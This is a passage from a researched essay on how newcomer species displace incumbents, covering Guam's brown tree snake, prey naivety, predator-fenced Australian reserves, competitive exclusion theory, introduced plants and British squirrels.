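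Reaching a new habitat is not always enough for a group to diversify either. *A global perspective on adaptive radiation* describes research on the jaws of early four-limbed vertebrates. Moving from water onto land had given these animals a new opportunity, but they evolved a wide range of jaws and diets only after a later innovation, when some of them began to eat plants.

Dominance may depend even more on external events. The Museum für Naturkunde's *Extinction drove diversification in early land vertebrates* (2015) describes a study of early land vertebrates from 315 to 200 million years ago, a period that included the largest known mass extinction. The study suggests that selective extinctions did more than new traits to determine which groups became dominant. Traits may still have mattered, though, because differences between groups affect which ones survive a selective extinction.

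The defence that an innovation also needs an opportunity can fit any result if researchers infer the opportunity from whether the innovation's owners prospered. To test it, they have to identify the opportunity without looking at who succeeded. They can do this for opportunities such as hummingbirds or mountain ranges, but usually not for a vague "open niche".

### Human intelligence has one origin

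Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, so its effects are harder to test than those of brain size, since larger brains have evolved many times. Human-level intelligence would even count as a failure under the usual sister-clade test, which compares numbers of species, because humans are one living species and their closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, are two. This mainly shows that the number of species is the wrong measure for an argument about control.

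If we measure population or land instead, humans are far ahead, and coin-toss luck is no longer a plausible explanation. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one for columbines, because the human branch also has upright walking, skilled hands, language and an unusual willingness to cooperate with strangers. We can't tell from one success which of these traits mattered, or whether any would have been enough alone.

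The case for intelligence has always depended more on watching how it works. We can watch people plan hunts, build fences and teach their children to do both, much as Hodges could watch hawkmoths leave pollen behind. This is strong evidence that intelligence helps creatures like us control other animals. It is much weaker evidence about a newcomer that has intelligence without our other traits, or has a different set of traits altogether.

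Humans had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so an observer who judged the trait by its early results would have badly underestimated it. Someone who judges a capable newcomer by its modest record so far may be making the same mistake. But an innovation with a modest record may also never make its owners dominant. Flamingos, for example, have had their remarkable bills for a very long time, and nobody expects them to become dominant.

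## Why do island animals fare so badly against introduced predators?

The replacements described so far mostly took millions of years, and fossils seldom show what killed the last members of a group. Introduced predators can destroy incumbents within decades, so biologists can watch it happen. On the Pacific island of Guam, a snake that arrived after the Second World War had wiped out most of the native forest birds by the mid-1980s. Most of these cases are not replacements in the strict sense, because a predator doesn't usually take over its victims' way of life, but they show more clearly than fossils can how a newcomer destroys incumbents.

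### How prey fail

To survive an encounter with a predator, an animal has to detect it, recognise it as dangerous, respond in a way that works against that kind of predator, and carry out the response well enough. *Prey naivety* is a failure to recognise a predator, or to respond to it effectively, because the two species lack a shared history.

The first two steps often depend on smell. Prey may pick up a new predator's scent without treating it as a warning, and *Novel predators emit novel cues* proposes that this happens because unfamiliar predators smell different from familiar ones. The ecologists Banks and Dickman divided naivety into levels, which *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* summarises. At the first level, prey don't recognise the predator, and at the second, they recognise it but respond wrongly. *Multi-trophic native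 and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* describes two more types. Some prey respond correctly but the predator's tactics are better, and others overreact, for example by hiding so long that they eat too little.

An animal that fails at any one of the four steps does not escape, however well it does the others. Suppose it has a 90% chance of getting each step right. It then escapes in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of encounters. If its chance of recognising the predator falls to 10%, it escapes in only about 7%, and perfect performance at the other three steps would raise that only to 10%.

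### How isolation removes defences

Remote islands have few predators because few can get there. Guam is more than 2,000 kilometres from New Guinea, the Philippines and Japan. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) explains that the island's native vertebrates were animals that could fly there, or small ones such as lizards, whose eggs could survive for weeks on floating vegetation.

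Defences take energy and time, so natural selection tends to remove them where nothing attacks. Flying birds have to grow and maintain large breast muscles. On an island without ground predators, birds with smaller muscles can put that energy into breeding, and over many generations the population may lose the ability to fly. Wariness tends to disappear too, because an animal that runs from every large shape has less time to eat. Breeding often slows as well, because on a crowded island where adults live long, a few well-fed young can do better than many hungry ones.

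New Zealand's kākāpō, a large flightless parrot, freezes when alarmed. This probably worked against birds of prey that hunted by sight, but it doesn't work against a cat or stoat following a scent. The kākāpō also breeds only every few years, so losses are harder to replace. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new predator kills 20% of each of two species every year. If the first species' population can grow by 50% a year before those losses, it still grows by 20%. If the second's can grow by only 5%, it shrinks by 16% a year, and after 20 years about 31 of every 1,000 animals are left.

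### The brown tree snake on Guam

Most of Guam's forest birds could fly, but flight didn't save them from the brown tree snake. The snake comes from eastern Indonesia, New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Australia. After the Second World War, salvage crews probably brought it to Guam by accident in derelict military equipment shipped from the New Guinea area. It hides by day and climbs through the trees at night, so nobody would have noticed it on the barges. The whole population descends from ten or fewer snakes, and possibly from one pregnant female, according to *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*.

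In the 1960s wildlife officials noticed that birds had vanished from the southern third of the island. By the end of the 1970s they were missing from the southern two thirds, and by 1985 most species were gone or confined to small pockets at the northern tip. These birds had survived typhoons and a naval bombardment that levelled some of the forests. Biologists suspected pesticides, which people had sprayed heavily against mosquitoes, or a disease like those that had ravaged Hawaii's birds. The island's wildlife agency hired Julie Savidge, a bird pathologist, to find the disease.

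In her thesis, *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*, Savidge (1986) found no evidence that disease had caused the decline. She examined 105 carcasses and tested live birds for viruses, bacteria and parasites. She also placed healthy birds from the American mainland and the nearby island of Saipan in areas where native birds remained, leaving 106 exposed to disease-carrying insects and protecting 80 from them. About a third received a drug that suppresses the immune system, to make infections easier to detect. The exposed birds did not die significantly more often than the protected ones. This test could have missed a disease that had already died out in the south, but such a disease would not explain why birds were still disappearing in the north.

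The evidence that the snake was responsible was much better. The timing of its spread north roughly matched that of the birds' retreat. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge 1987) reports that snakes often attacked bait birds in traps set where wild birds had declined, but rarely or never where wild birds were stable. Small mammals had also fallen by 94% in field habitats that researchers had trapped before the snakes came, which a bird disease could not explain. The mammals were still abundant in savanna, where snakes were rare. The snake was also the only known bird predator on Guam that was absent from the neighbouring islands.

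The contrast between Guam and its neighbours has since become less clear. *Seed dispersal as an ecosystem service* notes that most fruit-eating birds have declined in recent years on Rota, but held steady on Tinian and increased on Saipan. Snakes are evidently not the only threat to birds in the region, but none of these islands has had a collapse like Guam's.

When Savidge presented her conclusion to ornithologists in 1983, some doubted that a snake could do so much damage. Snakes rarely control the numbers of their prey, because they breed slowly and are usually scarce. A count of the snakes convinced many sceptics. At their peak there were about 100 per hectare, according to Rodda and colleagues, while comparable large snakes elsewhere reach at most 1 to 10. Even by a generous estimate, there were only about 26 birds per hectare before the decline, so the snakes would have outnumbered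 them by about four to one.

A predator that depends on one kind of prey goes hungry as that prey becomes rare, and its numbers usually fall before it has caught the last one. Guam's snakes could live on lizards and rats while they wiped out the birds. Night-active lizards were about five times as abundant on Guam as in the snake's native range. In the 1990s, forest plots on Guam that still had snakes held about 34 kilograms of lizards per hectare, compared with about 1 kilogram in one Peruvian rainforest.

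The birds also responded badly. One night Savidge found that a snake had entered a cage where six small songbirds called bridled white-eyes were sleeping side by side on a branch. It had eaten three, and the other three were still sitting close to its snout. White-eyes on Guam apparently had never evolved the habit of waking or flying off when a neighbour was eaten. This is a single incident in captivity, but it is a clear example of naivety.

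By October 1996, three of Guam's 12 native forest bird species survived in the wild, and one of them, the Mariana crow, was down to five birds. Island Conservation (2025), a group that removes invasive species from islands, now counts ten of the species as lost and the other two as too rare to fill their former role in the forest. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003), which used surveys of northern Guam from 1976 to 1998, found that most of the island's 25 resident bird species, including those outside the forest, had disappeared or seriously declined. Six of the 12 native lizard species also disappeared from Guam, though introduced competitors and other predators may have contributed. All the native lizard species survived on small offshore islets that the brown tree snake had not reached.

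Most of these losses were limited to Guam, and some of the species live elsewhere, such as the crow on Rota. No introduced birds have replaced the lost fruit-eaters.

### Extinctions on many islands

Guam is famous because it is extreme, so it alone can't show how often introduced predators cause extinctions. *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) covered 220 islands. Bird species were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more species of predatory mammal had become established after European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds that lived nowhere else, as one would expect if long isolation had left them naive about predators.

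This is a correlation, and islands with more introduced predators may also have had more settlers, farms and hunters. But the study is much better evidence than a list of disasters because it included islands regardless of what had happened to their birds. The team also found that the share of species now under threat was unrelated to the number of introduced predators. They suggest that the most vulnerable birds on those islands had already died out.

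In 2016 Tim Doherty and colleagues counted extinctions worldwide that researchers had linked to invasive predators. Island Conservation gives the totals as 142 extinct species of birds, mammals and reptiles, with another 596 threatened. Cats were linked to 63 of the extinctions, according to a table in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*. The table also includes the team's warning that most of the evidence was observational. They judged each predator's role from the literature and the Red List, the standard register of threatened species. Experts therefore think predators contributed to these 142 extinctions, but many had other causes too.

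Invasive species played a key role in 60% of global plant and animal extinctions, according to the *Media Release* (2023) from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments. They were the only driver in 16% of all the extinctions, according to the fuller text in YubaNet's *invasive alien species pose major global threats to nature*. Other factors therefore also contributed to nearly three quarters of the extinctions in which invasive species played a key role. These figures cover invasive plants, diseases and competitors as well as predators. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* reports that, for birds at least, predation has been the most important way in which invasive species cause extinctions.

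About 90% of the extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause happened on islands, according to IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* notes that islands make up only about 5% of the world's land but account for 61% of all extinctions since the 1500s. Together, these figures suggest that invasive species were a major cause of nearly nine in ten island extinctions and about one in seven elsewhere. This calculation is rough because the two sources may not count the same set of species.

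### Continents, and the Australian exception

Atkinson (1996) observes in *Introductions of wildlife as a cause of species extinctions* that introduced animals harm continental wildlife too, but less than island wildlife. Most continental prey evolved among many kinds of predator, so a new one is more likely to resemble something they already avoid. Continental prey also tend to live over larger areas, so if a predator eliminates one population, animals from another can recolonise, which the birds of a small island often can't do.

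Australia's desert mammals have had one of the highest recent extinction rates in the world, even though Australia is a continent. Moseby, Read and colleagues name cats and foxes introduced by Europeans as a major cause (*Exclusion of invasive predators triggers succession, competition and habitat diversification*, 2025). The worst-hit native mammals weighed between 35 grams and 5.5 kilograms.

The usual explanation is long isolation, which resembles the claim that South American mammals were easy prey for northern cats and dogs. But Australia had its own predators, including marsupial hunters, large lizards and snakes. If its mammals were naive, they were naive about how cats and foxes hunt rather than about predators in general.

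The newcomers' food supply also mattered, as it did on Guam. Introduced rabbits fed the cats and foxes and kept them numerous enough to wipe out rarer prey. When a viral disease killed many of the rabbits, the cats and foxes declined, and some of the larger native rodents recovered over wide areas. Rabbits and livestock had also stripped the vegetation that small mammals used for food and cover, which probably contributed to the extinctions.

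### Can prey catch up?

Prey can become less naive by learning within a lifetime or by evolving over several generations. Some are less naive than their history would suggest and react to the scent of predators they did not evolve with. *Olfactory cues and the value of information* reports that Australian bush rats show signs of stress when they encounter fox urine or fur. *Native reptiles alter their foraging in the presence of the olfactory cues* reports that native reptiles feed differently when they smell invasive mammals. Neither result shows that the animals survive more often, since an animal that detects a predator can still be too slow to escape.

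Small populations are less likely to evolve a defence against a new predator in time, however useful it would be. Suppose that 1% of a population of 10,000 birds inherit a habit of fleeing from the predator. The predator halves the number of naive birds each year, while the number of wary ones holds steady. After seven years about 77 naive birds and 100 wary ones remain, and the population can recover. An island with only 200 birds would have started with two wary ones, and a storm could kill both.

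*Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* proposes that conservationists deliberately use natural selection, because threatened animals released among introduced predators often die quickly. It attributes these deaths mainly to the animals' naivety and the high density of predators. Naivety is more dangerous where predators are dense, because an animal that meets a cat every week has more chances to make a fatal mistake than one that meets a cat once in its life.

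### What happens when the predators are gone

If introduced predators are keeping native animal numbers low, native populations should recover when the predators are removed. Moseby and colleagues tested this at the Arid Recovery Reserve in South Australia, where a fence 1.8 metres high encloses 60 square kilometres of desert. Managers cleared it of rabbits, cats and foxes between 1998 and 2001. The team trapped small mammals inside and outside the fence from 1998 to 2023 and caught 8,712 animals.

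At the start, catches were the same on both sides. Later, after wet years, catches of spinifex hopping mice were up to 33 times as high inside as outside. The table gives totals for the whole period. The team trapped more often inside, so the last column gives the ratio of catches per site visit, based on 314 visits inside and 220 outside. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Species | Average weight | Caught inside | Caught outside | Ratio per site visit |
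|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plains mouse | 35.7 g | 769 | 86 | 6.3 |
| Spinifex hopping mouse | 32.2 g | 4,145 | 432 | 6.7 |
| Forrest's mouse | 16.5 g | 40 | 29 | 1.0 |
| House mouse (introduced) | 11.9 g | 1,020 | 764 | 0.9 |
| Bolam's mouse | 11.7 g | 908 | 139 | 4.6 |
| Stripe-faced dunnart | 11.1 g | 142 | 42 | 2.4 |
| Fat-tailed dunnart | 9.3 g | 76 | 87 | 0.6 |

The fence also kept out rabbits, so the native rodents could have increased because they had more to eat. Moseby and colleagues think this was a minor cause. Better-fed rodents should have been heavier or bred faster, but those inside the fence showed no clear difference in either. Some species also increased before the plants had time to recover. The study's main weakness is that it covered a single reserve, so anything else unusual about that patch of desert could have affected the result.

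Recovery was slow and uneven. The two largest rodents had been missing from the area, and plains mice did not appear until seven years after the reserve began. As plains mice and hopping mice became common, Bolam's mouse, which had flourished in the early years, fell back to about the same numbers inside the reserve as outside. With the predators gone, competition among the rodents mattered again. Many other mammals never came back on their own, because more than 60% of the area's native species had died out locally or altogether.

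On islands, people can often remove the predators completely. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* reports 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from 998 islands over more than a century, with a success rate of 88%. An attempt counted as a success if the invader was gone, but native animals can recover only if some survive nearby or people bring them back. Guam is too large and forested to clear easily, but trapping has kept part of an air base safe enough for a small population of Micronesian starlings, according to *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*. In all these cases, the incumbents depended on a third species, humans, to remove the newcomer.

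### Ability or mismatch?

The brown tree snake climbs well, hunts at night, eats almost any small animal and can go a long time without food. But Rodda and colleagues conclude that its ecology and behaviour are not unique, and that many other snakes could have done similar damage. It also makes mistakes about what it can eat. On Guam it has bitten sleeping babies, apparently trying to eat them, and has swallowed paper towels. In New Guinea and Australia, the same species lives in forests full of birds.

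House mice and Bolam's mice weigh almost the same, and both faced the same cats and foxes outside the desert fence. House mice come from Eurasia, where their ancestors lived with both predators, and over the whole period they did about as well outside the fence as inside. Bolam's mice, which are native to Australia, did much better inside. This is consistent with shared history protecting prey, but house mice also breed very fast, and native competitors may have held them back inside the fence. Forrest's mouse, another native, showed no difference, but the team caught only 69.

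*Novel predators emit novel cues* cites research that averaged results from many studies and found that introduced predators have twice the impact of native ones on native prey. Native predators are not worse hunters in general, so the difference probably depends more on what the prey are prepared for, or on how numerous the introduced predators become.

The number of brown tree snakes seems to have mattered a great deal on Guam. With 100 snakes per hectare, even a fairly good defence may fail. The snake also reduced birds that people had introduced. Some of these birds probably came from places with tree-climbing snakes, so inherited naivety is a poor explanation for their decline.

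The snake succeeded because it attacked sleeping birds in a way they had never had to defend against, and because it had enough other food to keep doing so until they were gone. It did not need the general superiority that the argument from human dominance credits for a newcomer's success. A more capable newcomer might find such weaknesses more often, and might overcome prey that recognise it and flee. But even a newcomer of ordinary ability can defeat incumbents that are safe from every rival they have known.

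## Does sharing a niche decide whether a newcomer displaces a native?

*Niche overlap*, the extent to which two species need the same food or space, is by itself a poor predictor of whether a newcomer will displace a native. Two species must overlap somewhat to compete, but the outcome also depends on how much better the newcomer competes, and sometimes on a disease or predator that has nothing to do with the shared resources. A newcomer can also wipe out natives without living as they do, as the brown tree snake did to most of Guam's forest birds.

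### Gause's tubes and Hardin's principle

The Russian biologist Georgii Gause complained in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) that biologists had talked a great deal about that struggle but had scarcely tried to find out what it was. He tried to find out by growing three species of single-celled *Paramecium* in tubes, with bacteria and yeast for food. Each species reached a stable population when grown alone. When he put *P. caudatum* in with *P. aurelia*, *P. caudatum* died out, but it survived alongside *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure, attributes the different outcomes to diet. *P. bursaria* lived mostly on the yeast, whereas the other two species both relied mostly on bacteria floating in the tube.

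Shared food doesn't explain why *P. aurelia* survived and *P. caudatum* didn't. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* better tolerated the waste that builds up in a tube. Which species had the advantage would therefore depend on whether success required using up food quickly or withstanding waste.

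*Competitive exclusion* is the loss of one of two species because both depend on the same limiting resources. Hardin (1960) summarized the idea in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that don't interbreed live in the same place and in exactly the same way, the one that multiplies even slightly more slowly will eventually die out. Hardin added that this must always happen, because no two species multiply at precisely equal rates.

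He compared the two species to two savers at a bank. One earns 2% interest and the other 2.01%, and whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each saver's money. The saver with the higher rate eventually has all the money, but this can take a very long time. If the two start out equal, that saver needs about 70,000 years to have a thousand times as much as the other.

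Hardin accepted that no experiment could refute the principle, because when two similar species go on living together, a believer can always conclude that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. He defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which nobody can test in isolation either, because every real object has forces acting on it. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), published in the same journal a few months later, objected that the principle as usually stated had little justification and might lead people to neglect important evidence.

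The objection is fair, and Hardin's own best example also shows how little the principle predicts. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the survivor varied between trials, no matter how carefully the team controlled those conditions.

### How large an advantage does a newcomer need?

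A more useful theory would say how much overlap is too much. The standard starting point is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, given here in the form used by Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*. With the newcomer as species 1 and the native as species 2, they are

(1/*N*₁) d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁(1 − *a*₁₁*N*₁ − *a*₁₂*N*₂)

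(1/*N*₂) d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂(1 − *a*₂₁*N*₁ − *a*₂₂*N*₂)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of individuals, *t* is time, and the left-hand sides are the growth rates per individual. Each *r* is the rate at which a species would grow without crowding. The *a*s measure the effects of crowding. *a*₂₁ is the fraction of the native's growth that each newcomer takes away, *a*₁₂ is the fraction of the newcomer's growth that each native takes away, and *a*₁₁ and *a*₂₂ are each species' effect on itself.

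Suppose the newcomer has filled the habitat and only a few natives are left. On its own, the newcomer settles at 1/*a*₁₁ individuals, so the native grows at a rate of *r*₂(1 − *a*₂₁/*a*₁₁). This is positive only if *a*₂₁ is smaller than *a*₁₁, which means newcomers hold back each other more than they hold back natives. By the same reasoning, a few newcomers can increase among many natives only if *a*₁₂ is smaller than *a*₂₂. The species coexist if both conditions are true, because each then recovers whenever it becomes rare.

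The ecologist Peter Chesson rearranged these two conditions into one. He defined niche overlap, ρ, and the ratio of the two species' competitive abilities, *k*₁/*k*₂, as

ρ = √(*a*₁₂*a*₂₁ / *a*₁₁*a*₂₂)

*k*₁/*k*₂ = √(*a*₂₁*a*₂₂ / *a*₁₂*a*₁₁)

The species coexist when

ρ < *k*₁/*k*₂ < 1/ρ.

If a newcomer is 1.3 times as able as the native and their overlap is 0.8, the upper limit is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the newcomer excludes the native. If the overlap is 0.5, the limit is 2 and both survive. A species can survive and still be harmed, as the last column of this table shows.

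| Niche overlap (ρ) | Advantage above which the native dies out (1/ρ) | Native numbers beside a newcomer 1.3 times as able, as a share of its numbers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0% |

A newcomer with a large enough competitive advantage excludes the native even when their niches overlap little. With an overlap of 0.2, a newcomer with six times the native's competitive ability still excludes it. If the newcomer's ability is 100 times the native's, the native survives only if the overlap is below 0.01.

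The condition also allows for a kind of incumbency effect. If each species holds back the other more than itself, ρ is greater than 1. Then, if their competitive abilities are not too different, neither can increase from small numbers when the other is common. The species that arrived first keeps the habitat, even if the latecomer is a somewhat better competitor.

"Ability" in these equations comes from the same four crowding effects as the overlap, so it isn't a trait like strength or intelligence that someone could measure in one species alone. When Song and colleagues derived the *a*s from a model of what the species eat, they found that almost any change that altered the overlap also altered the ratio of abilities. A change in diet that reduces the overlap can therefore make coexistence harder, if it also makes their abilities less equal. Chesson's condition is reliable for two species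 that follow these equations, but there is no comparably simple version for a community of many species.

### Testing the theory on introduced plants

Plants are good subjects for testing these ideas because they stay in place, nearly all of them need light, water and the same few nutrients, and people have moved thousands of species around the world. Simha et al. (2022) describe the ecologist David Tilman's rule that when species compete for a single resource, the one that can persist at the lowest level of that resource wins. For example, a grass that can survive on less nitrogen than its neighbours will reduce the nitrogen in the soil until they can't survive.

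MacDougall, Gilbert and Levine (2009) argued in *Plant invasions and the niche* that newcomers should seldom have much impact on natives if they depend on being different from them to get established. Ecologists had long expected successful invaders to be the ones that used something the natives did not, but the paper argued that this expectation confuses getting established with doing harm. A deep-rooted plant can establish among shallow-rooted natives because it draws on water they don't reach, but for the same reason it leaves them most of theirs. The most damaging newcomer needs what the natives need and is much better at getting it.

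In 2009, MacDougall and his co-authors took two results as signs that competitive advantages matter more than niche differences, though the evidence was thin. In New Zealand, where botanists have records of failed introductions as well as successful ones, introduced plants were more likely to establish themselves if they were closely related to the natives. In California, introduced grasses were more likely to become serious weeds if they were only distantly related to the natives. This interpretation uses kinship as a stand-in for ecological similarity, but distant relatives can differ in ability and niche at the same time.

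A more direct test is whether each species can increase when it is rare and the other is common, which the equations require for coexistence. In a 2003 experiment on Californian grasses, introduced and native grasses each increased in plots dominated by the other. On this evidence the two groups can coexist, even though the natives appear to have lost on California's hills.

Statistical summaries of many experiments also suggest that coexistence is common. In 2018 Peter Adler and colleagues combined 39 studies that measured how strongly plants affect their own species and others. Where both effects were harmful, plants held back their own species four to five times as strongly as other species, on average. That corresponds to a niche overlap of very roughly 0.2 to 0.25, so a newcomer would need to be four or five times as strong a competitor as a native to exclude it. But many of these plants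 already lived together, and the studies could not include pairs in which one species had excluded the other long ago.

Another summary from 2018, by Marina Golivets and Kimberly Wallin, covered 192 studies of competition between pairs of plants. Introduced plants did better than natives mainly because they tolerated competition well, and they were not especially good at suppressing their neighbours. Tolerance (a low *a*₁₂) lets a newcomer in, while suppression (a high *a*₂₁) drives a native out. If the finding holds outside experiments, we would expect many successful introductions and few extinctions.

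### Many arrivals, few extinctions

In 2008 the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines published a study of introduced species on islands. According to The New York Times (2008), New Zealand has 22,000 non-native plants, mostly in gardens and on farms, and 2,069 of them have spread on their own. Those 2,069 outnumber the native plant species, yet botanists had documented only three extinctions among the natives. If native plants usually died out when they shared basic needs with a more vigorous newcomer, far more of them should have gone extinct.

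The worldwide figures are similar. *Widespread homogenization of plant communities in the Anthropocene* counts 10,138 plant species that have established themselves outside their native range and 1,065 that have gone extinct for any reason. Downey and Richardson (2016) think introduced plants are a serious threat, but in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* they found no native plant extinction that anyone could attribute entirely to introduced plants. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists alien species among the causes of 39 of 153 plant extinctions, but "alien species" includes grazing animals and diseases, and most extinctions have several causes.

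Some of these newcomers and natives hardly meet. Many introduced plants live in abandoned fields and cities and could not survive in the forest next door. A count for a whole country makes them seem to share a habitat even though they live in different places.

### Are the extinctions still to come?

The main reply is that exclusion is slow. The equations show how this could create an *extinction debt*, the set of species that are still present but will die out because conditions no longer allow them to persist. In the example with an overlap of 0.8 and a newcomer 1.3 times as able, the native, once rare, declines at only 4% of the rate at which it would grow uncrowded. If that growth rate is 0.5 per year, the population falls by about 2% a year, and 1,000 plants would take roughly 345 years to fall to one. Most introduced plants have been present for much less time.

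Plant species can also take unusually long to die out. Downey and Richardson note that some seeds may stay alive in the soil for more than 400 years, so a species can be missing above ground without being extinct. They divide a species' decline into six stages, from deaths exceeding births in one place to the loss of the last plant and seed, and argue that introduced plants have clearly pushed natives through the early stages. In one New Zealand study, 24% of the native plant species disappeared during 26 years of invasion by the vine *Clematis vitalba*. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous species but none of the tall trees, as one would expect if long-lived plants take longer to disappear.

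Debts of this kind exist, at least after habitat loss. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* examined 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of long-lived specialist plants in each matched the past landscape better than the present one, which suggests that some were already bound to die out. Short-lived butterflies showed no such lag over about 40 years. The evidence for introduced plants is more ambiguous. A study of Chile's Robinson Crusoe Islands, *Strong indication of an extinction‐based saturation of the flora on the Pacific*, found about the same number of species per plot in two surveys and inferred that the islands may be full, so that further arrivals will displace natives. But the islands' small size or the grazing animals that people brought there could endanger rare plants even without competition.

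Replying that extinctions may take centuries is unsatisfying, because the same reply could explain away any number of surviving natives. Ecologists can test for delayed extinction sooner by measuring whether native populations grow or shrink when they are rare in heavily invaded ground, as they did with the Californian grasses, and by counting seeds and seedlings as well as adults. If the populations are shrinking, a model can estimate how long they will last. Removing the newcomer from some plots would show whether it is the cause. Ecologists can also compare islands invaded at different times. If extinctions are delayed, the islands invaded earliest should have lost more natives, after allowing for farming and grazing.

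The low number of extinctions so far is good evidence that introduced plants rarely exclude natives quickly, but weak evidence that they will never exclude them at all. A native plant's decline to a few refuges would also be a real loss, even though a count of extinctions would not include it.

### Red and grey squirrels

Grey squirrels from North America have replaced native red squirrels in nearly all of England and Wales. Landowners released the greys repeatedly between 1876 and the 1920s. In Britain, red squirrels now survive mostly in Scotland, parts of northern England and a few islands, such as Anglesey and the Isle of Wight. They are still common in much of continental Europe.

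The two species overlap a lot. Both are active by day, nest in trees and eat mainly tree seeds. Greys weigh nearly twice as much and reach higher densities in broadleaf woods, partly because they digest acorns better. Reds do better in large conifer forests, where the small seeds support few greys. The newcomer's advantage therefore depends on the kind of woodland, much as *P. caudatum*'s depended on the waste in the tube.

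Competition from grey squirrels seems to affect red squirrels mainly through their young. In 2004 John Gurnell, Luc Wauters and colleagues compared woods with and without greys in northern England and northern Italy. Adult reds persisted about as well with greys as without them, but fewer young reds joined the population. Such a population can look healthy for years while it ages. In Italy, greys have replaced reds without any sign of the disease that makes the British case harder to interpret, so competition can be enough to displace reds.

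The disease is squirrelpox, caused by a virus that greys carry, usually without becoming ill. Most reds that catch it die within a few weeks. In 2003 Daniel Tompkins, Andrew White and Michael Boots built a model of the two species and compared it with the historical replacement of reds in Norfolk. With competition alone, reds lasted much longer in the model than they had in Norfolk. Adding the virus brought the model close to the real pace. Steven Rushton and colleagues later estimated that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where greys carried the virus than where they did not. The places they compared may also have differed in other ways, such as woodland or climate, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

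A biologist who measured only diets and nest sites would have underestimated the speed of the red squirrels' decline many times over. One could fit the virus into Chesson's condition afterwards by treating it as a very large competitive advantage for greys.

Greys have since become scarce in the Irish midlands, and reds have returned, as the pine marten, a tree-climbing predator related to weasels, has recovered. Gamekeepers had nearly eliminated martens from most of Britain and Ireland by the early twentieth century. In 2018 Emma Sheehy and colleagues tested whether the same pattern held in Scotland, identifying individual martens from the DNA in hairs left at feeders. Where martens had been more active, greys were less likely to be present and reds more likely. The study was observational, and people were also trapping greys in parts of Scotland, but finding the same pattern in two countries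 makes coincidence less plausible.

The return of the martens reduced the greys' advantage, though the overlap between the two squirrels probably changed little. Reds evolved alongside martens, and in an experiment in Northern Ireland they visited feeders less when the feeders smelled of marten, while greys did not. Greys are also heavier and spend more time on the ground. In this case the newcomer is the naive prey, and the incumbent benefits from having evolved with the predator.

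Martens also eat red squirrels, so the benefit has limits. Joshua Twining and colleagues used camera traps across Northern Ireland and reported in 2022 that martens helped reds in native broadleaf woods but reduced them in plantations of non-native conifers. Conservationists had often hoped to protect reds from greys in those plantations. A red squirrel population's survival can therefore depend on which trees people planted.

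### How well does overlap predict displacement?

Nobody has a general figure for how often high overlap leads to displacement. A simple figure would be hard to interpret because, under Chesson's condition, a native can coexist with an evenly matched newcomer but be displaced by a slightly better one at the same overlap. High overlap doesn't favour the newcomer over the native, either. Botany One's *Fighting for resources* describes a native plant that excludes a closely related introduced one.

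Low overlap in one resource can also be misleading. Introduced plants that can use nitrogen from the air, which most natives can't, often do great damage even though they should compete little with natives for nitrogen. The extra nitrogen lets them grow tall and shade everything else. MacDougall and colleagues argue that this competition for light does most of the harm, and measuring only the overlap in nitrogen would miss it.

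Overlap in food and space also leaves out predators and disease, which are often deadlier than competition. According to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause the extinction of native species. Overlap leaves out habitat change too. If people clear a forest, plants that thrive in the open may seem to have displaced the forest plants, even though the clearing would have removed the forest plants anyway. Overlap is most useful when the newcomer mainly affects natives by taking resources, the habitat is fairly stable, and someone has measured the newcomer's advantage there. Red and grey squirrels seemed to meet these conditions until biologists studied the virus.

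## Can a newcomer ruin incumbents by changing their environment?

A newcomer can also harm incumbents by changing the conditions they live in. The largest known case is the Great Oxidation Event, which began about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen released by bacteria started to build up in the air. Most organisms at the time lived without oxygen, and many had little protection against it. The oxygen eventually shut these organisms out of most of the planet's surface. There is no direct evidence of a mass extinction, though popular accounts often say that the oxygen killed most life on Earth.

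### Why oxygen took so long to build up

The newcomers were cyanobacteria. Photosynthesis uses light to turn carbon dioxide into sugar, a process that needs electrons. Other photosynthetic bacteria take electrons from dissolved iron, hydrogen or sulphide, which are scarce in many places. Cyanobacteria take them from water, which leaves oxygen. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* (West, 2022) describes this oxygen as an unwanted by-product that the cells had to discard.

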